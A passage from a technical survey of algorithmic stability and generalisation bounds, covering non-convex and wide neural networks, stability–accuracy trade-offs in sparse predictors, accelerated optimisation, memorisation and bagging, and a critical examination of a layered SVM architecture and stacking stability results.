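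Charles and Papailiopoulos instead assume that the training error satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition: half the squared length of the gradient is at least a positive constant μ times the amount by which the training error exceeds its minimum. Non-convex objectives can satisfy this condition, but it rules out local minima that are not global. In the two-layer example without the penalty, the condition holds wherever u² + v² is bounded away from zero and fails at u = v = 0, where the gradient vanishes although the error is large.

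The PL condition bounds pointwise hypothesis stability, the change in loss at the removed point. The argument is short if the network can fit every training set perfectly:

1. Train without point i until the loss on the other m − 1 points is zero.
2. On the full training set, the gradient at these weights comes only from point i, so its length is at most L/m.
3. By the PL condition, the training error there is at most L²/(2μm²).
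4. All of that error comes from point i, which has a weight of 1/m. The loss at point i is therefore at most L²/(2μm).

For exact minimisers in general, Charles and Papailiopoulos prove a bound of 2L²/(μ(m − 1)). Unlike uniform stability, this bound is compatible with a perfect fit. With coin-flip labels, though, the loss at a removed point doesn't shrink as m grows, so μ has to fall like 1/m and the bound stops improving. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, note a similar problem for very wide networks on typical random inputs, where the relevant ratio grows in proportion to m and the bound becomes uninformative whatever the labels.

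Charles and Papailiopoulos also prove uniform stability under the PL condition, but only by assuming that the minima for neighbouring training sets correspond one to one. They call this assumption "extremely strict", and it generally fails if there are infinitely many minima.

### Wide networks with one hidden layer

Richards and Kuzborskij avoid assuming the PL condition by showing that the loss of a wide network is nearly convex. Their network has one hidden layer of N units, whose outputs are summed with fixed weights of ±1/√N. Training changes only the weights into the hidden layer. The loss is the squared error, and its curvature has two parts. The first comes from the slope of the network's output and is never negative. The second is the residual times the curvature of the output, which is at most of order 1/√N because each unit has a small output weight. Any negative curvature comes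 from the second part, so it shrinks as the network gets wider.

With little negative curvature, the two runs separate slowly even with a constant step size. Richards and Kuzborskij measure the squared distance between the weights for full gradient descent, averaged over training sets and over which point is replaced. If N is at least of order (ηT)³, the average gap is at most a constant times

(η/m + η²T/m²) × the sum of the training errors at every step

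This bound depends on the labels. A network that fits its data quickly accumulates little training error and has a small gap, whereas slow progress raises the bound. If N is at least of order (ηT)⁵, the accumulated training error can also be bounded. When ηT is at most m and some set of weights at distance D from the start fits the training data perfectly, the gap is of order D²/m. This result recovers an earlier bound by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, which distinguishes true labels from random ones.

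Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, lowered the width required for the full result from (ηT)⁵ to (ηT)³. Richards and Kuzborskij had bounded the distance between the two runs by how far each moves from its starting point, which is of order √(ηT). Lei and colleagues use the fact that the training sets differ in only one point to get a bound of order (ηT)^1.5/m. At width m = 1,000 and ηT = 32, this lowers the bound from 5.7 to 0.18, ignoring constants.

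Lei and colleagues choose ηT of order √m. If the best network lies at a bounded distance from the starting weights, the test error comes within order 1/√m of the best possible. For 1,000 training points, the required width is of order 32,000 units, compared with 32 million in the earlier analysis. A network with 10,000 hidden units allows ηT up to about 22 instead of 6, so with η = 0.1 training can run for about 215 steps instead of 63. They prove the same rates for SGD, for the test error averaged over the steps of the run. SGD needs about m gradient computations, compared with about m^1.5 for full gradient descent.

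Both papers assume bounded inputs and labels and a smooth, bounded activation function such as the sigmoid. Their proofs use second derivatives, so they do not cover the common ReLU activation, max(0, z). They also cover only networks with one hidden layer, require early stopping, and bound the gap on average rather than with high probability.

### Networks whose weights can be rescaled

Ma and colleagues cover deeper networks, including ones with ReLU, using a property called homogeneity. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number a multiplies its output by a^H. The model v·u·x is 2-homogeneous, since doubling both weights quadruples the output. For a two-class problem, only the sign of the output matters, so the predictions depend on the direction of the weight vector but not its length.

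The proof therefore tracks the direction of the weight vector w. A step of size η changes the direction as much as a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) would if w had length 1. The loss is max(0, −y f(x)), and small steps on it shorten w whenever the prediction is wrong. For H = 3, if ‖w‖ falls like 1/√t, steps of order 1/√t change the direction as much as steps of order 1/t would at length 1, and the non-convex argument needs steps of order 1/t. This matters in practice because Ma and colleagues found that steps of order 1/√t gave faster training and better accuracy than steps of order 1/t for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

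The theorem requires H above 2, which a deep network can satisfy if the weights of all but its last three layers are rescaled to length 1. The loss must have bounded gradients and be approximately smooth. The labels must be noisy, so that even the best weights have some test loss. The training loss, measured with the weights rescaled to length 1, must also stay above half of that lowest achievable test loss throughout training. This excludes networks that have memorised noisy labels, including those of Zhang and colleagues. If the training loss fell below this level, the gap between test and training loss would be at least half the lowest achievable test loss.

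Like the non-convex bound of Hardt and colleagues, the resulting bound is proportional to T^(q/(q+1))/m. Here q is at least 4 and depends on the smoothness of the loss and on how far its largest value exceeds the lowest achievable one. The number of steps T can grow almost as fast as m^(1+1/q) while the bound still shrinks to zero, which Ma and colleagues describe as allowing several passes over the data. The number of passes is m^(1/q), up to a constant. In their worked example q is at least 34, so m^(1/q) is at most about 1.2 for a thousand training points and 1.5 for a million.

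## What stability costs in accuracy

Small steps and early stopping keep the stability bounds for networks low, but a network that stops training early may fit its data badly. Test error is training error plus the generalisation gap, and stability limits only the gap. More stability therefore lowers test error only if the model still fits its training data well, and for several kinds of problem theorists have proved that this is impossible beyond a certain level of stability.

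### How much stability is free

Estimating an average is the simplest case. Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1, and replacing one of the m points can change the estimate by at most b. The sample average meets this limit with b = 2/m, because replacing a point changes its value by at most 2. A smaller b forces errors on some data sets. Suppose one data set contains only 1s and another only −1s. Turning the first into the second takes m replacements, so the two estimates differ by at most mb. The true averages differ by 2, so at least one estimate is off by 1 − mb/2 or more.

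*Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* proves that this bound is exact. The lowest possible worst-case mean squared error is the larger of (1 − mb/2)² and 1/(√m + 1)². For m = 1,000 and b = 0.002, it is 0.0009. Lowering b by a tenth, to 0.0018, raises the error to 0.01, and lowering b to 0.001 raises it to 0.25. An estimator that always outputs 0 has a worst-case error of 1. Lowering b to 2/m therefore doesn't reduce the best possible accuracy, but no estimate is useful when b is much lower than that.

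Stability reduces accuracy more when the data are unbounded and only their mean square is known to be at most 1. One extreme value can then move the sample average by any amount, so a worst-case guarantee requires cutting off extreme values, even though they may contribute substantially to the average. To keep the best achievable accuracy, the limit b on this movement must be of order 1/√m instead of 1/m, which is 100 times as large for 10,000 points. If b limits only the average movement over all choices of the replaced point, it can again be of order 1/m.

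### Sparse predictors

A sparse predictor gives most features a weight of zero, which makes it easier to interpret and reduces the computation needed to run it. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, proved that an algorithm designed to find such predictors cannot be uniformly stable. Their weak definition of sparsity requires only that, when two features are identical on every training point, at least one of the algorithm's best solutions leaves one of the two unused.

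The theorem covers algorithms that rank all weight vectors on the training set and return one of the best. Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, lists four conditions on the ranking:

- Changing a feature that two candidates both ignore leaves their order unchanged.
- Adding a training point that a candidate predicts exactly never lowers its rank.
- Adding a feature that is zero everywhere changes nothing.
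- The order of the features doesn't matter.

The proof duplicates every feature. The two copies are interchangeable, so one best solution uses only the first copies and another uses only the second. Now add a training point with label 0 whose first copies are all zero. The solution that uses the first copies predicts this label exactly and stays among the best. Without the added point, the solution that uses the second copies is equally good, and its prediction on that point can be far from 0. Uniform stability is therefore at least as large as the worst loss the algorithm can have on an input labelled 0 in a problem with half as many features, and this lower bound doesn't shrink as m grows.

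The Lasso minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Removing one training point can change its predictions a lot, even with two features. Suppose 999 training points have input (1, 1) and answer 1, one point has input (0, 1) and answer 0, and λ = 0.1. The Lasso returns the weights (0.95, 0), which predict 0 at (0, 1). Without the point at (0, 1), the weights (0, 0.95) minimize the objective just as well as (0.95, 0), and they predict 0.95 there.

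A fixed rule for breaking ties doesn't make the Lasso stable. If the odd point is (1, 0) instead, again with the answer 0, the Lasso returns (0, 0.95). Removing the odd point from either set leaves the same 999 points, so the algorithm returns the same solution in both cases. Whichever solution that is, the output at the removed point changes by at least 0.475 in one of the cases. The same is true with a million copies of (1, 1).

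A penalty on the squared length of the weights, again with λ = 0.1, spreads the weight across both features. Removing the odd point (0, 1) changes the output there by only 0.0025. But the output at that point was 0.47 instead of 0 even before the removal, so the stable predictor never fitted it. In *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009) showed that any penalty that is strongly convex on bounded domains, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, gives uniform stability.

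The ordinary support vector machine (SVM) penalises squared length and is uniformly stable. The 1-norm SVM instead penalises the absolute size of the coefficient on each training point's kernel function, and the theorem applies to it. Xu reproduces other researchers' comparison of the two on five standard data sets. With a linear kernel, the two had almost the same error rates.

| Data set | Error, ordinary SVM | Error, 1-norm SVM | Support vectors, ordinary | Support vectors, 1-norm |
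|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 14.7 | 13.0 | 36.4 | 15.1 |
| Pima | 24.3 | 24.6 | 51.2 | 4.9 |
| Wbc | 5.7 | 5.9 | 10.1 | 4.8 |
| Bupa | 32.6 | 32.5 | 71.9 | 4.0 |
| Sonar | 25.9 | 25.5 | 53.7 | 14.7 |

With other kernels the results went both ways. On Sonar, the ordinary SVM's error was lower with a polynomial kernel (15.9 against 20.3 per cent) and much higher with a Gaussian kernel (46.7 against 24.3). The theorem concerns the worst training set, so sparse predictors can still be accurate. Real data seldom contain exact duplicates of features together with a single point that distinguishes them. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved both that the Lasso is not uniformly stable and that its test error approaches that of the best linear predictor as m grows, if the penalty shrinks slowly enough.

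The instability comes from having to choose between nearly interchangeable features, not from sparsity alone. When the task is to estimate many averages, most of them zero, soft thresholding moves each sample average towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. The result is sparse, but one training point moves each estimate no further than it moves the corresponding sample average.

### Faster optimisation

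Training by repeated steps involves a trade-off between stability and speed. In *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) bound the average excess test error, the amount by which test error exceeds the lowest achievable, by the sum of two terms. The first is the generalisation gap, which on average is at most s, the largest change in loss when one training point is replaced. The second is the optimisation error, the amount by which training error still exceeds its minimum when training stops. The bound holds because the minimum training error is, on average, no higher than the test error of the best predictor.

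For any m, every algorithm has an average excess of at least c/√m on some problem with a convex, smooth loss and a bounded set of weights, where c depends on the smoothness and the size of the set. The proof uses two data sources that call for different predictors but can't be reliably told apart using m points. The bound implies that, in the worst case over such problems, s plus the optimisation error is at least c/√m at every step of training.

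If s is at most S/m after T steps, for some S that grows with T, this floor also limits how fast the optimisation error can fall. When m = (2S/c)², S/m is half of c/√m, so the optimisation error must be at least the other half, c²/(4S). If the optimisation error doesn't depend on m, the same limit applies at every sample size. Gradient descent has S proportional to T, so its error can't fall faster than 1/T. Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum to each step, has an error that falls like 1/T², so its S must grow at least like T².

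The table compares the known upper bounds for quadratic losses, with m = 2,000, a step size of 0.1, gradient norms of at most 1 and a starting point at distance 1 from the minimum.

| Steps | s, gradient descent | Optimisation error, gradient descent | s, accelerated | Optimisation error, accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.002 | 1.1 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.002 |
| 447 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 40 | 0.0001 |

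Gradient descent reaches its lowest total, 0.09, after 447 steps, and the accelerated method reaches its lowest, 0.13, after 18. Acceleration takes 96 per cent fewer steps but doesn't improve the accuracy that the bounds can guarantee. Running the accelerated method for 447 steps would make the guarantee worthless. Chen and colleagues suggest stopping where the two errors are about equal.

Experiments with logistic regression on 500 points from a breast-cancer data set tested the growth rates by changing one point and measuring how far the weights moved, in 50 repetitions. The distance grew in proportion to T for gradient descent and to T² for the accelerated method. In a simulation with 2,000 points and 200 features, the accelerated method's test error rose, widening the gap from its training error. The sum of estimated stability and optimisation error followed the test error closely.

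Chen and colleagues proved the T² bound only for quadratic losses and conjectured that it holds for all smooth convex ones. Attia and Koren (2021) disproved this in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* by constructing problems on which the instability of accelerated gradient descent grows exponentially with the number of steps. The trade-off between speed and stability is a worst-case result for a whole class of problems, so the faster method may also be more stable on a particular data set. For strongly convex losses the lower bound is c/m, and the constants in the argument are too loose to give a useful limit on convergence speed.

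### Examples that appear only once

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2020) gives a reason why accurate predictors may have to be unstable. He models the data as a mixture of many subgroups, some common and many rare. In a sample from such a long-tailed mixture, many subgroups appear exactly once.

Suppose half of all examples come from a few common groups and the other half from 1,000 rare groups, each with a frequency of 0.0005. All members of a group share one label, chosen by a fair coin flip, so the labels of other groups don't help predict it. With m = 1,000 training points, about 607 rare groups don't appear, 303 appear once and 90 appear more than once.

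An algorithm that fits every training point makes mistakes only on the unseen groups. These make up 30.3 per cent of the population, and it guesses half of them correctly, so its test error is 15.2 per cent, the lowest possible. An algorithm that does not learn from single examples also guesses on the 303 groups that appeared once, which raises the error by 7.6 points to 22.7 per cent.

Suppose an algorithm has uniform stability β, measured on the probability of a wrong label. Without its single example of a rare group, the algorithm labels that group correctly with probability 0.5, so with the example the probability is at most 0.5 + β. The excess test error is therefore at least 0.152 × (0.5 − β). For β = 0.05, the test error is at least 22 per cent, and the algorithm loses almost all the benefit of the single examples.

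Feldman's theorem covers groups whose frequencies the learner doesn't know. The excess test error is at least

τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen groups whose training example the predictor gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group, given that it appeared once. The full bound adds similar terms for groups that appeared twice, three times and so on. In the small case, τ₁ is 0.0005 and guessing gets about 152 of the 303 examples wrong, which gives the 7.6 points again. If the tail is long, τ₁ is of order 1/m, and the m training points include many single examples, so the total can be substantial. If nearly all single examples are oddities that will never recur, τ₁ is close to zero and there is no reason to fit them.

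A learner usually can't tell the two kinds apart. Suppose the sample also contained 303 such outliers. Fitting all 606 single examples would still be the best policy, because skipping them loses the same 7.6 points and fitting the outliers does no harm. An algorithm with near-optimal test error can therefore end up memorising outliers.

The main assumption is that a rare group's label cannot be predicted from the other groups. If it can, the predictor is right without the group's single example, and removing that example changes little. Retraining experiments are needed to find out how often real examples can be fitted only by memorising them.

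The argument also does not apply to weaker forms of stability. In the small case, removing a once-seen example changes the expected loss at that example by 0.5, and the average change over all training points is 0.15. The average change at a fresh example is below 0.0001, because a fresh example seldom comes from the same rare group as the removed one. The memorising algorithm is therefore very stable in the sense of hypothesis stability, and its leave-one-out error is a good estimate of its test error.

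### Averaging over subsamples

The main remedy for instability is bagging, introduced by the statistician Leo Breiman in 1996, which trains many predictors on random parts of the data and averages their outputs. In the variant that theorists find easiest to analyse, each predictor gets r of the m points, drawn without replacement. Evgeniou, Pontil and Elisseeff (2004), in *Leave One Out Error, Stability, and Generalization of Voting Combinations of Classifiers*, calculated its uniform stability. A given point is in a subsample with probability r/m, and removing it changes only the predictors that trained on it, each by at most β_r, the base algorithm's stability on r points. The average over all subsamples therefore changes by at most

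(r/m) × β_r

Whether this is an improvement depends on how fast the base algorithm's β falls as the training set grows. Take r = m/2. If β is 1 at every size, averaging halves it. If β falls like 1/m, training on half the data doubles β, and averaging cancels the increase. If β falls like 1/m², training on half the data quadruples β, and the bound for the average is twice the bound for a single predictor trained on all the data. Evgeniou and colleagues point out that this compares bounds, and that the actual errors need not follow the same pattern.

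An SVM with fixed λ is the middle case, so bagging leaves its bound at κ²/(2λm). Evgeniou and colleagues instead used the same C = 1/(2λm), the largest influence of a single point, for all machines. Bagging then multiplies the bound by r/m, but at least part of this gain in stability is ordinary regularisation, because a fixed C on a smaller training set means a larger λ.

They tested this on handwritten digits and several smaller data sets, each split at random 50 times into training and test data. On each split they trained one SVM on all the training data and 30 more, each on a random 40 per cent of it. With C = 0.5, an upper bound on the leave-one-out error, computed without retraining, was closer to the test error for the average of the 30 SVMs than for the single SVM. With a large C the bound was poor for both, because it amounted to counting support vectors.

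Averaging 30 SVMs did not reduce the test error. With the settings tuned on validation data, the single SVM and the average had error rates of 25.5 and 25.6 per cent on a breast-cancer set, and 15.4 and 15.9 per cent on a heart-disease set. Smaller subsamples led to higher error rates, as this table shows.

| Data set | One SVM, all data | Average of 30 | Average of 100, each on 10% | Average of 100, each on 5% |
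|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 23.0% | 23.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Thyroid | 5.1% | 5.1% | 6.5% | 22.2% |

With the same C, training each machine on 5 per cent of the data cuts the stability bound by a factor of 20. On the thyroid data, that left each machine only seven of the 140 training points, and the error rate quadrupled. The bound also requires fixed weights in the average, such as equal ones. It doesn't cover a second machine that learns how to combine the first ones, because removing a point then changes that machine's inputs too.

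### A guarantee for any base algorithm

The factor r/m is a modest gain for a very unstable algorithm. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a much stronger result by averaging over which point is removed. It needs no assumption about the data or the base algorithm, except that the outputs are bounded, here between 0 and 1. Let F be the average over all subsamples of r points, F₋ᵢ the same average computed without point i, and p = r/m. For every training set and every input x, the mean over i of (F(x) − F₋ᵢ(x))² is at most

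p / (4(1 − p)(m − 1))

Equivalently, if a share δ of the training points each change the output by more than ε when removed, then δε² is at most this number. The proof has three steps:

1. F₋ᵢ is the average over just those subsamples that happen to leave out point i. The difference between F and F₋ᵢ is therefore the covariance between a subsample's output and the presence of point i in it, divided by 1 − p.
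2. The presence of one point in a subsample is almost independent of the presence of another. A single quantity can't correlate strongly with many nearly independent ones, so the squared covariances, added up over all m points, are at most about p(1 − p) times the variance of the output.
3. An output between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4.

For 1,000 points and subsamples of half the data, the squared changes from removing each point in turn add up to at most 0.25. If every removal has the same effect, each changes the output by at most 0.016. The bagged majority vote on 500 heads and 500 tails comes close to this limit. Removing one flip changes it by about 0.013, compared with as much as 1 without bagging.

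The guarantee also allows a single point to have a large effect. If the base algorithm returns 1 whenever a particular point is in its subsample and 0 otherwise, removing that point changes the bagged output from 0.5 to 0. The guarantee therefore doesn't imply uniform stability, and it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which all concern the most influential point. In the long-tail example, the prediction for a rare group depends on one training point in a thousand, so even the predictor that memorises everything is stable in this averaged sense.

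Bagging makes that predictor more stable but less confident. Half of the subsamples contain a group's single example, and predictors trained on them give its label a probability of 1. The rest give it 0.5, so the bagged probability is 0.75. The predicted label is still right, so the error rate stays at 15.2 per cent. Removing the example lowers the probability to 0.5, a change of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Bagging also makes the Lasso less sparse. If the Lasso returns (0.95, 0) on subsamples with the odd point and (0, 0.95) on the others, the average is about (0.475, 0.475), which uses both copies of the feature.

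The theorem gives no information about accuracy, because it holds even for a useless base algorithm. For a convex loss such as squared error, the bagged predictor's loss is never higher than the average loss of the predictors it combines. But those predictors are trained on r points instead of m, so the drop in accuracy depends on how much worse the base algorithm does with less data.

Moderate stability requires leaving only a little data out of each subsample. With subsamples of 90 per cent of 1,000 points, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.047, and with subsamples of half the data it is at most 0.016. For a fixed p, this bound falls like 1/√m. For it to fall like 1/m, the rate Bousquet and Elisseeff require of uniform stability, r has to stay constant as m grows, so each predictor learns from a handful of points however large the data set is.

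## Retraining without one point: a support vector machine against layers of them

The stability bound for bagging does not apply when a second machine learns how to combine the first ones. The Feature Graph Architecture (FGA), a tree of SVMs described in a 2013 preprint, can be compared directly with a single SVM because the tree starts out identical to one. Its designers retrained both models, leaving out one point at a time.

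### A tree that starts as one machine

The designers tune a linear SVM for regression by cross-validation, then divide its input features among the first-layer nodes of a tree. With 25 features and five per node, the first layer has five nodes, and a root node takes their five outputs as its inputs. More features, or fewer per node, require more layers. Initially, each first-layer node has the tuned SVM's weights for its own features and every later node adds up its inputs, so the tree's output equals the SVM's.

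The algorithm then trains a new SVM at each node, one node at a time, and keeps it only if it lowers the training error of the whole tree. The tree therefore never fits the training data worse than the single SVM does.

A tree of linear nodes is itself a linear function. If a first-layer node computes 2x₁ + x₂ and the root multiplies the result by 3, the node contributes 6x₁ + 3x₂ to the output, and a single SVM could have those weights too. The tree differs from the SVM only in how training chooses the weights. Training the single SVM penalises the squared length of all its weights together, whereas training the tree penalises each node's weights separately, using the same C that the designers had tuned for the single SVM.

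### Accuracy

On a synthetic task with 25 inputs, where the target is the square of their sum, the single SVM had a test error of 0.537 and the tree 0.333. Searching for a better way to group the features lowered the tree's error to 0.323. Linear regression had an error of 1.508, a two-layer neural network 0.959 and a random forest 0.753. Replacing the SVMs in the tree with small neural networks gave an error of 0.754, so the layered arrangement also improved on the plain network.

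The SVMs here were presumably linear, since nonlinear kernels were left to future work. If so, linear regression, the SVM and the tree can all represent the same set of functions, and the differences between 1.508, 0.537 and 0.333 come entirely from how each method sets its weights. The task also suits the tree, because all 25 inputs count equally toward the answer and any grouping of them gives useful partial sums.

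On four standard regression data sets, the gains ranged from large to almost nothing.

| Data set | Training points | Test points | Features | Test error, SVM | Test error, FGA | Test error, FGA with searched grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 300 | 206 | 13 | 6,883 | 5,204 | 3,872 |
| Triazines | 100 | 60 | 60 | 977.1 | 745.1 | 749.2 |
| Pyrim | 40 | 34 | 27 | 179.3 | 177.7 | 151.1 |
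| Space GA | 500 | 3,200 | 6 | 537,717 | 537,717 | 536,642 |

On Housing, the tree cut the test error by 24 per cent, and by 44 per cent with the best of up to 50 random groupings. On Space GA, no retrained node lowered the training error, so the tree stayed identical to the SVM, and trying random groupings gained only 0.2 per cent. The designers attribute this to the data set having only six features.

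These results are single numbers without error bars, and one test set has only 34 points. The tree's extra freedom lowered the training error on three of the four data sets, but a single SVM with a weaker penalty could have done the same. The designers tuned C over eight values from 0.25 to 32, though a single penalty on all the weights can't be loosened for only some groups of features. The experiments also lack a control, a linear SVM with a separate penalty for each group, which would show whether the gain comes from the layers or from the looser penalty.

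A theorem in the preprint is meant to show that the gains carry over to new data. With high probability, the tree's test error minus the SVM's is at most the difference between their training errors plus a slack term. The slack is proportional to the number of nodes and falls like 1/√m. The designers conclude that a lower training error brings a lower test error once m is large enough. For a given m, the theorem guarantees this only if the training error falls by more than the slack. With six nodes of five features each, inputs of length at most 1 and m = 300, the slack is about 7.7 even if the guarantee may fail 30 per cent of the time. On the Pyrim dataset, before the search over groupings, the tree's training error was 25 per cent below the SVM's, but its test error was only 1 per cent below.

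### What moved when one point was removed

Both models were trained on 50 points, with five features per node and two layers, then retrained with one point removed. The SVM's weights moved by at most about 0.002, while the tree's moved by roughly 0.0035 to 0.0065. The changes in test error covered about the same range for both models, from 0 to about 0.008, but were distributed differently.

The weights of the two models are not quite comparable, because the tree has more of them and changes in different layers can cancel without affecting any prediction. Both models are linear functions of the same features, so multiplying out the tree's weights would give a list comparable to the support vector machine's.

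Two further experiments varied the number of features per node, which also changed the number of layers. The table gives the change in error after removing one point and the ratio of that change to the change for a single SVM on the same data.

| Features per node | Layers, 64 features | Change, 64 features | Ratio to SVM | Layers, 256 features | Change, 256 features | Ratio to SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
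| 2 | 6 | 0.0295 | 3.0 | 8 | 0.0092 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.0200 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.0096 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.0171 | 1.8 | 3 | 0.0085 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.0144 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.0035 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.0174 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.0074 | 3.9 |
| Single SVM | 1 | 0.0098 | 1 | 1 | 0.0019 | 1 |

Every tree changed more than the SVM it started from. The designers say the ratio approaches three as nodes and layers increase. This fits the 64-feature data but not the 256-feature data, where most ratios are between 3.9 and 5.1. The ratio also doesn't rise steadily with depth. On 256 features, the eight-layer tree changed slightly less than the four-layer one, and the two trees with two layers differ by a factor of two.

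Some of the depths also look wrong. A tree over 64 features needs three layers at four features per node and two layers at eight. The table lists four and three, which are correct for 256 features. With the depths corrected, the 64-feature ratios do rise with depth, from 1.5–1.8 at two layers to 2.0 at three and 3.0 at six.

Even a correct depth can overstate how many of a tree's layers have learned anything. In one run, the designers found that only a few nodes had been worth retraining and that most of the upper layers just passed sums along.

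The ratios are higher on 256 features partly because their denominator, the change in the single SVM, was five times smaller there than on 64 features. Every tree on 256 features changed less than the single SVM did on 64. The tables don't include the spread between removed points, and in the 50-point experiment the change ranged from 0 to 0.008 depending only on which point was removed. The tables also omit accuracy, and the accuracy results omit stability, so we can't tell how accuracy changed for a given loss of stability.

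### A formula that adds up the nodes

The designers explain the larger changes with a formula for the tree's stability:

β_FGA = β_SVM + Σ β_v × (product of the weights on the path from node v to the output)

where the sum runs over the retrained nodes. The reasoning starts from the untrained tree, whose output changes by β_SVM when a point is removed. Retraining node v adds a correction to the output. If removing the point changes that correction by β_v at the node, the later nodes multiply the change by their weights on its way to the output. Suppose β_SVM is 0.01 and two first-layer nodes each have a β_v of 0.005. If the root has weights of 1, the total is 0.02, twice the SVM's value. If the root has weights of 3, it is 0.04.

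The designers assume that the first-layer values of β_v add up to roughly β_SVM, which gives the factor of two whenever only the first layer has been retrained. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for SVMs gives some support for this assumption, because it is proportional to the squared length of the input, and the squared lengths of the feature groups add up to that of the whole input.

As an equality, the formula is wrong. Changes at different nodes can have opposite signs and cancel, and the removal that moves one node most may hardly move another. At best, the argument gives an upper bound, and even that needs three repairs:

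- The path weights also change when a point is removed. The sum must use the larger of the old and new path weights, or it misses the part of the change that comes from two layers shifting together.
- The correction at a node is the new SVM's output minus the old one's. Its β_v can be as large as the two machines' values added together, so using the new SVM's value alone is not enough.
- Both runs must retrain the same nodes. Suppose retraining a node lowers the total training loss from 10.00 to 9.99, and lowers the loss at point i by 0.05. The loss on the other points then rises by 0.04, so without point i the algorithm keeps the old node. The two trees differ by the entire correction, which is at least 0.05 at point i, however stable the node's own SVM is.

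The search over groupings has the same weakness as the rule for keeping nodes, because removing a point can change which of 50 groupings the search selects.

The starting value β_SVM is also a problem. These SVMs have a free bias, and the example of tied labels that rules out uniform stability for such classifiers also works for regression. The preprint's definition of stability hides this because it uses "there exists" where Bousquet and Elisseeff's uses "for all", so it doesn't bound the worst case. The majority vote would meet the preprint's definition with β = 0, since removing one flip from 100 heads changes nothing, but its β under Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition is 1.

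The measured changes are not enough to determine β, because β is a maximum over all training sets and the experiments sampled very few. For an SVM with no bias, inputs of length 1 and the smallest C in the designers' tuning range, Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem guarantees that removing one point changes the output by at most 0.25. The largest change in the 50-point experiment was about 0.008.

The factor of two fits the ratios in the tables moderately well for 64 features but badly for 256, where four of the five ratios are well above it. Retraining in the upper layers, or path weights above 1, could explain the excess. Checking this would require each node's β and the path weights for the same runs, but the tables give only totals.

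### Does stacking add or multiply?

Stacking, the general name for training one model on the outputs of others, has its own stability theory, which gives the opposite result. *Stacking and Stability* (Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev, 2019) bounds the hypothesis stability of a stack by the product of the hypothesis stabilities of the base models and of the combiner, the model that learns from their outputs. These values are usually far below 1, so each extra base model makes the bound smaller. For three nearest-neighbour classifiers with k₁, k₂ and k₃ neighbours, combined by a ridge regression with penalty λ, the bound is k₁k₂k₃/(λm⁴), where m is the number of training points. With five neighbours each, λ = 1 and 1,000 points, that is about 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.005 for one of the classifiers alone.

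The product cannot be right, because a combiner could ignore its training data and always return the first base model's output. That combiner's stability is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the base models are. But the stack is then identical to the first base model, so it changes as much as that model does when a training point is removed.

Multiplying the separate bounds is a mistake because it assumes the stack can change only when all its parts change together, when a change in one part is enough to change the output. Arsov and colleagues justify the multiplication by saying that the base algorithms and the combiner run independently. But the algorithms all train on the same data with the same point removed, and the combiner's training inputs are the base models' outputs.

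Arsov and colleagues claim a further gain from training the base models on bootstrap samples, random samples of m points drawn with replacement. They multiply the bound by the probability that the removed point is in more than half of the samples. But they give the chance that any one sample contains the point as 0.632/m, when the correct value is 0.632. With three samples and 1,000 points, the multiplier should be 0.69, but their figure gives about one in a million. The FGA is a kind of stack, and all ten of its trees changed more than the single SVM, as they would if the effects added. If the effects multiplied, the changes would have been far smaller.

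*Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) has a proof for a different two-stage learner, and there the effects do add. This learner uses the training data to decide how much weight to give each of several kernels, then fits a ridge regression with the weighted combination. To compare the predictors before and after one point is replaced, the proof puts a third predictor between them, with the new kernel but the old training set. The total change in output is then at most the sum of two parts:

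- With the kernel fixed, replacing the point changes any output by at most 2ΛR²Y/(λm). Here Λ is the total weight on the kernels, R² the largest value of any kernel k(x, x), and Y the size of the largest label.
- With the training set fixed, changing the kernel changes any output by at most ΛR²Y/(λ²m) times the size of the change in the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training points.

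With Λ = R = Y = 1, λ = 0.1 and 1,000 points, the fixed-kernel part of the bound is 0.02, and the other part is 0.1 times the change in the kernel matrix, whose norm can be as large as 1,000. If the kernel weights change by 0.001 in total, the matrix can change by 1, which adds 0.1 to the bound. If they change by 0.01, the bound can grow by 1, which makes it useless for labels no larger than 1. So the stage that chooses the kernel has to be about as stable as the regression that follows it. A small λ magnifies changes in the kernel, much as large path weights do in the FGA.

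This requirement can be avoided by scaling every kernel matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1. The matrix then changes by at most 2, however much the kernel weights move, and the whole bound is 0.22. But with λ still at 0.1, the penalty is so large relative to the kernel that the predictions at the training points, taken together, shrink to less than 1 per cent of the size of the labels. The learner is stable mainly because it predicts almost zero everywhere.

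### Letting the combiner be unstable

*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) avoids bounding how much the combiner changes. It treats the first stage as choosing a set of predictors and the second as picking one from that set. The first stage is β-stable if, after one training point is replaced, every predictor in the old set has a counterpart in the new one whose loss is within β of its own on every example. The second stage can pick any predictor in the set, and its choice need not be stable.

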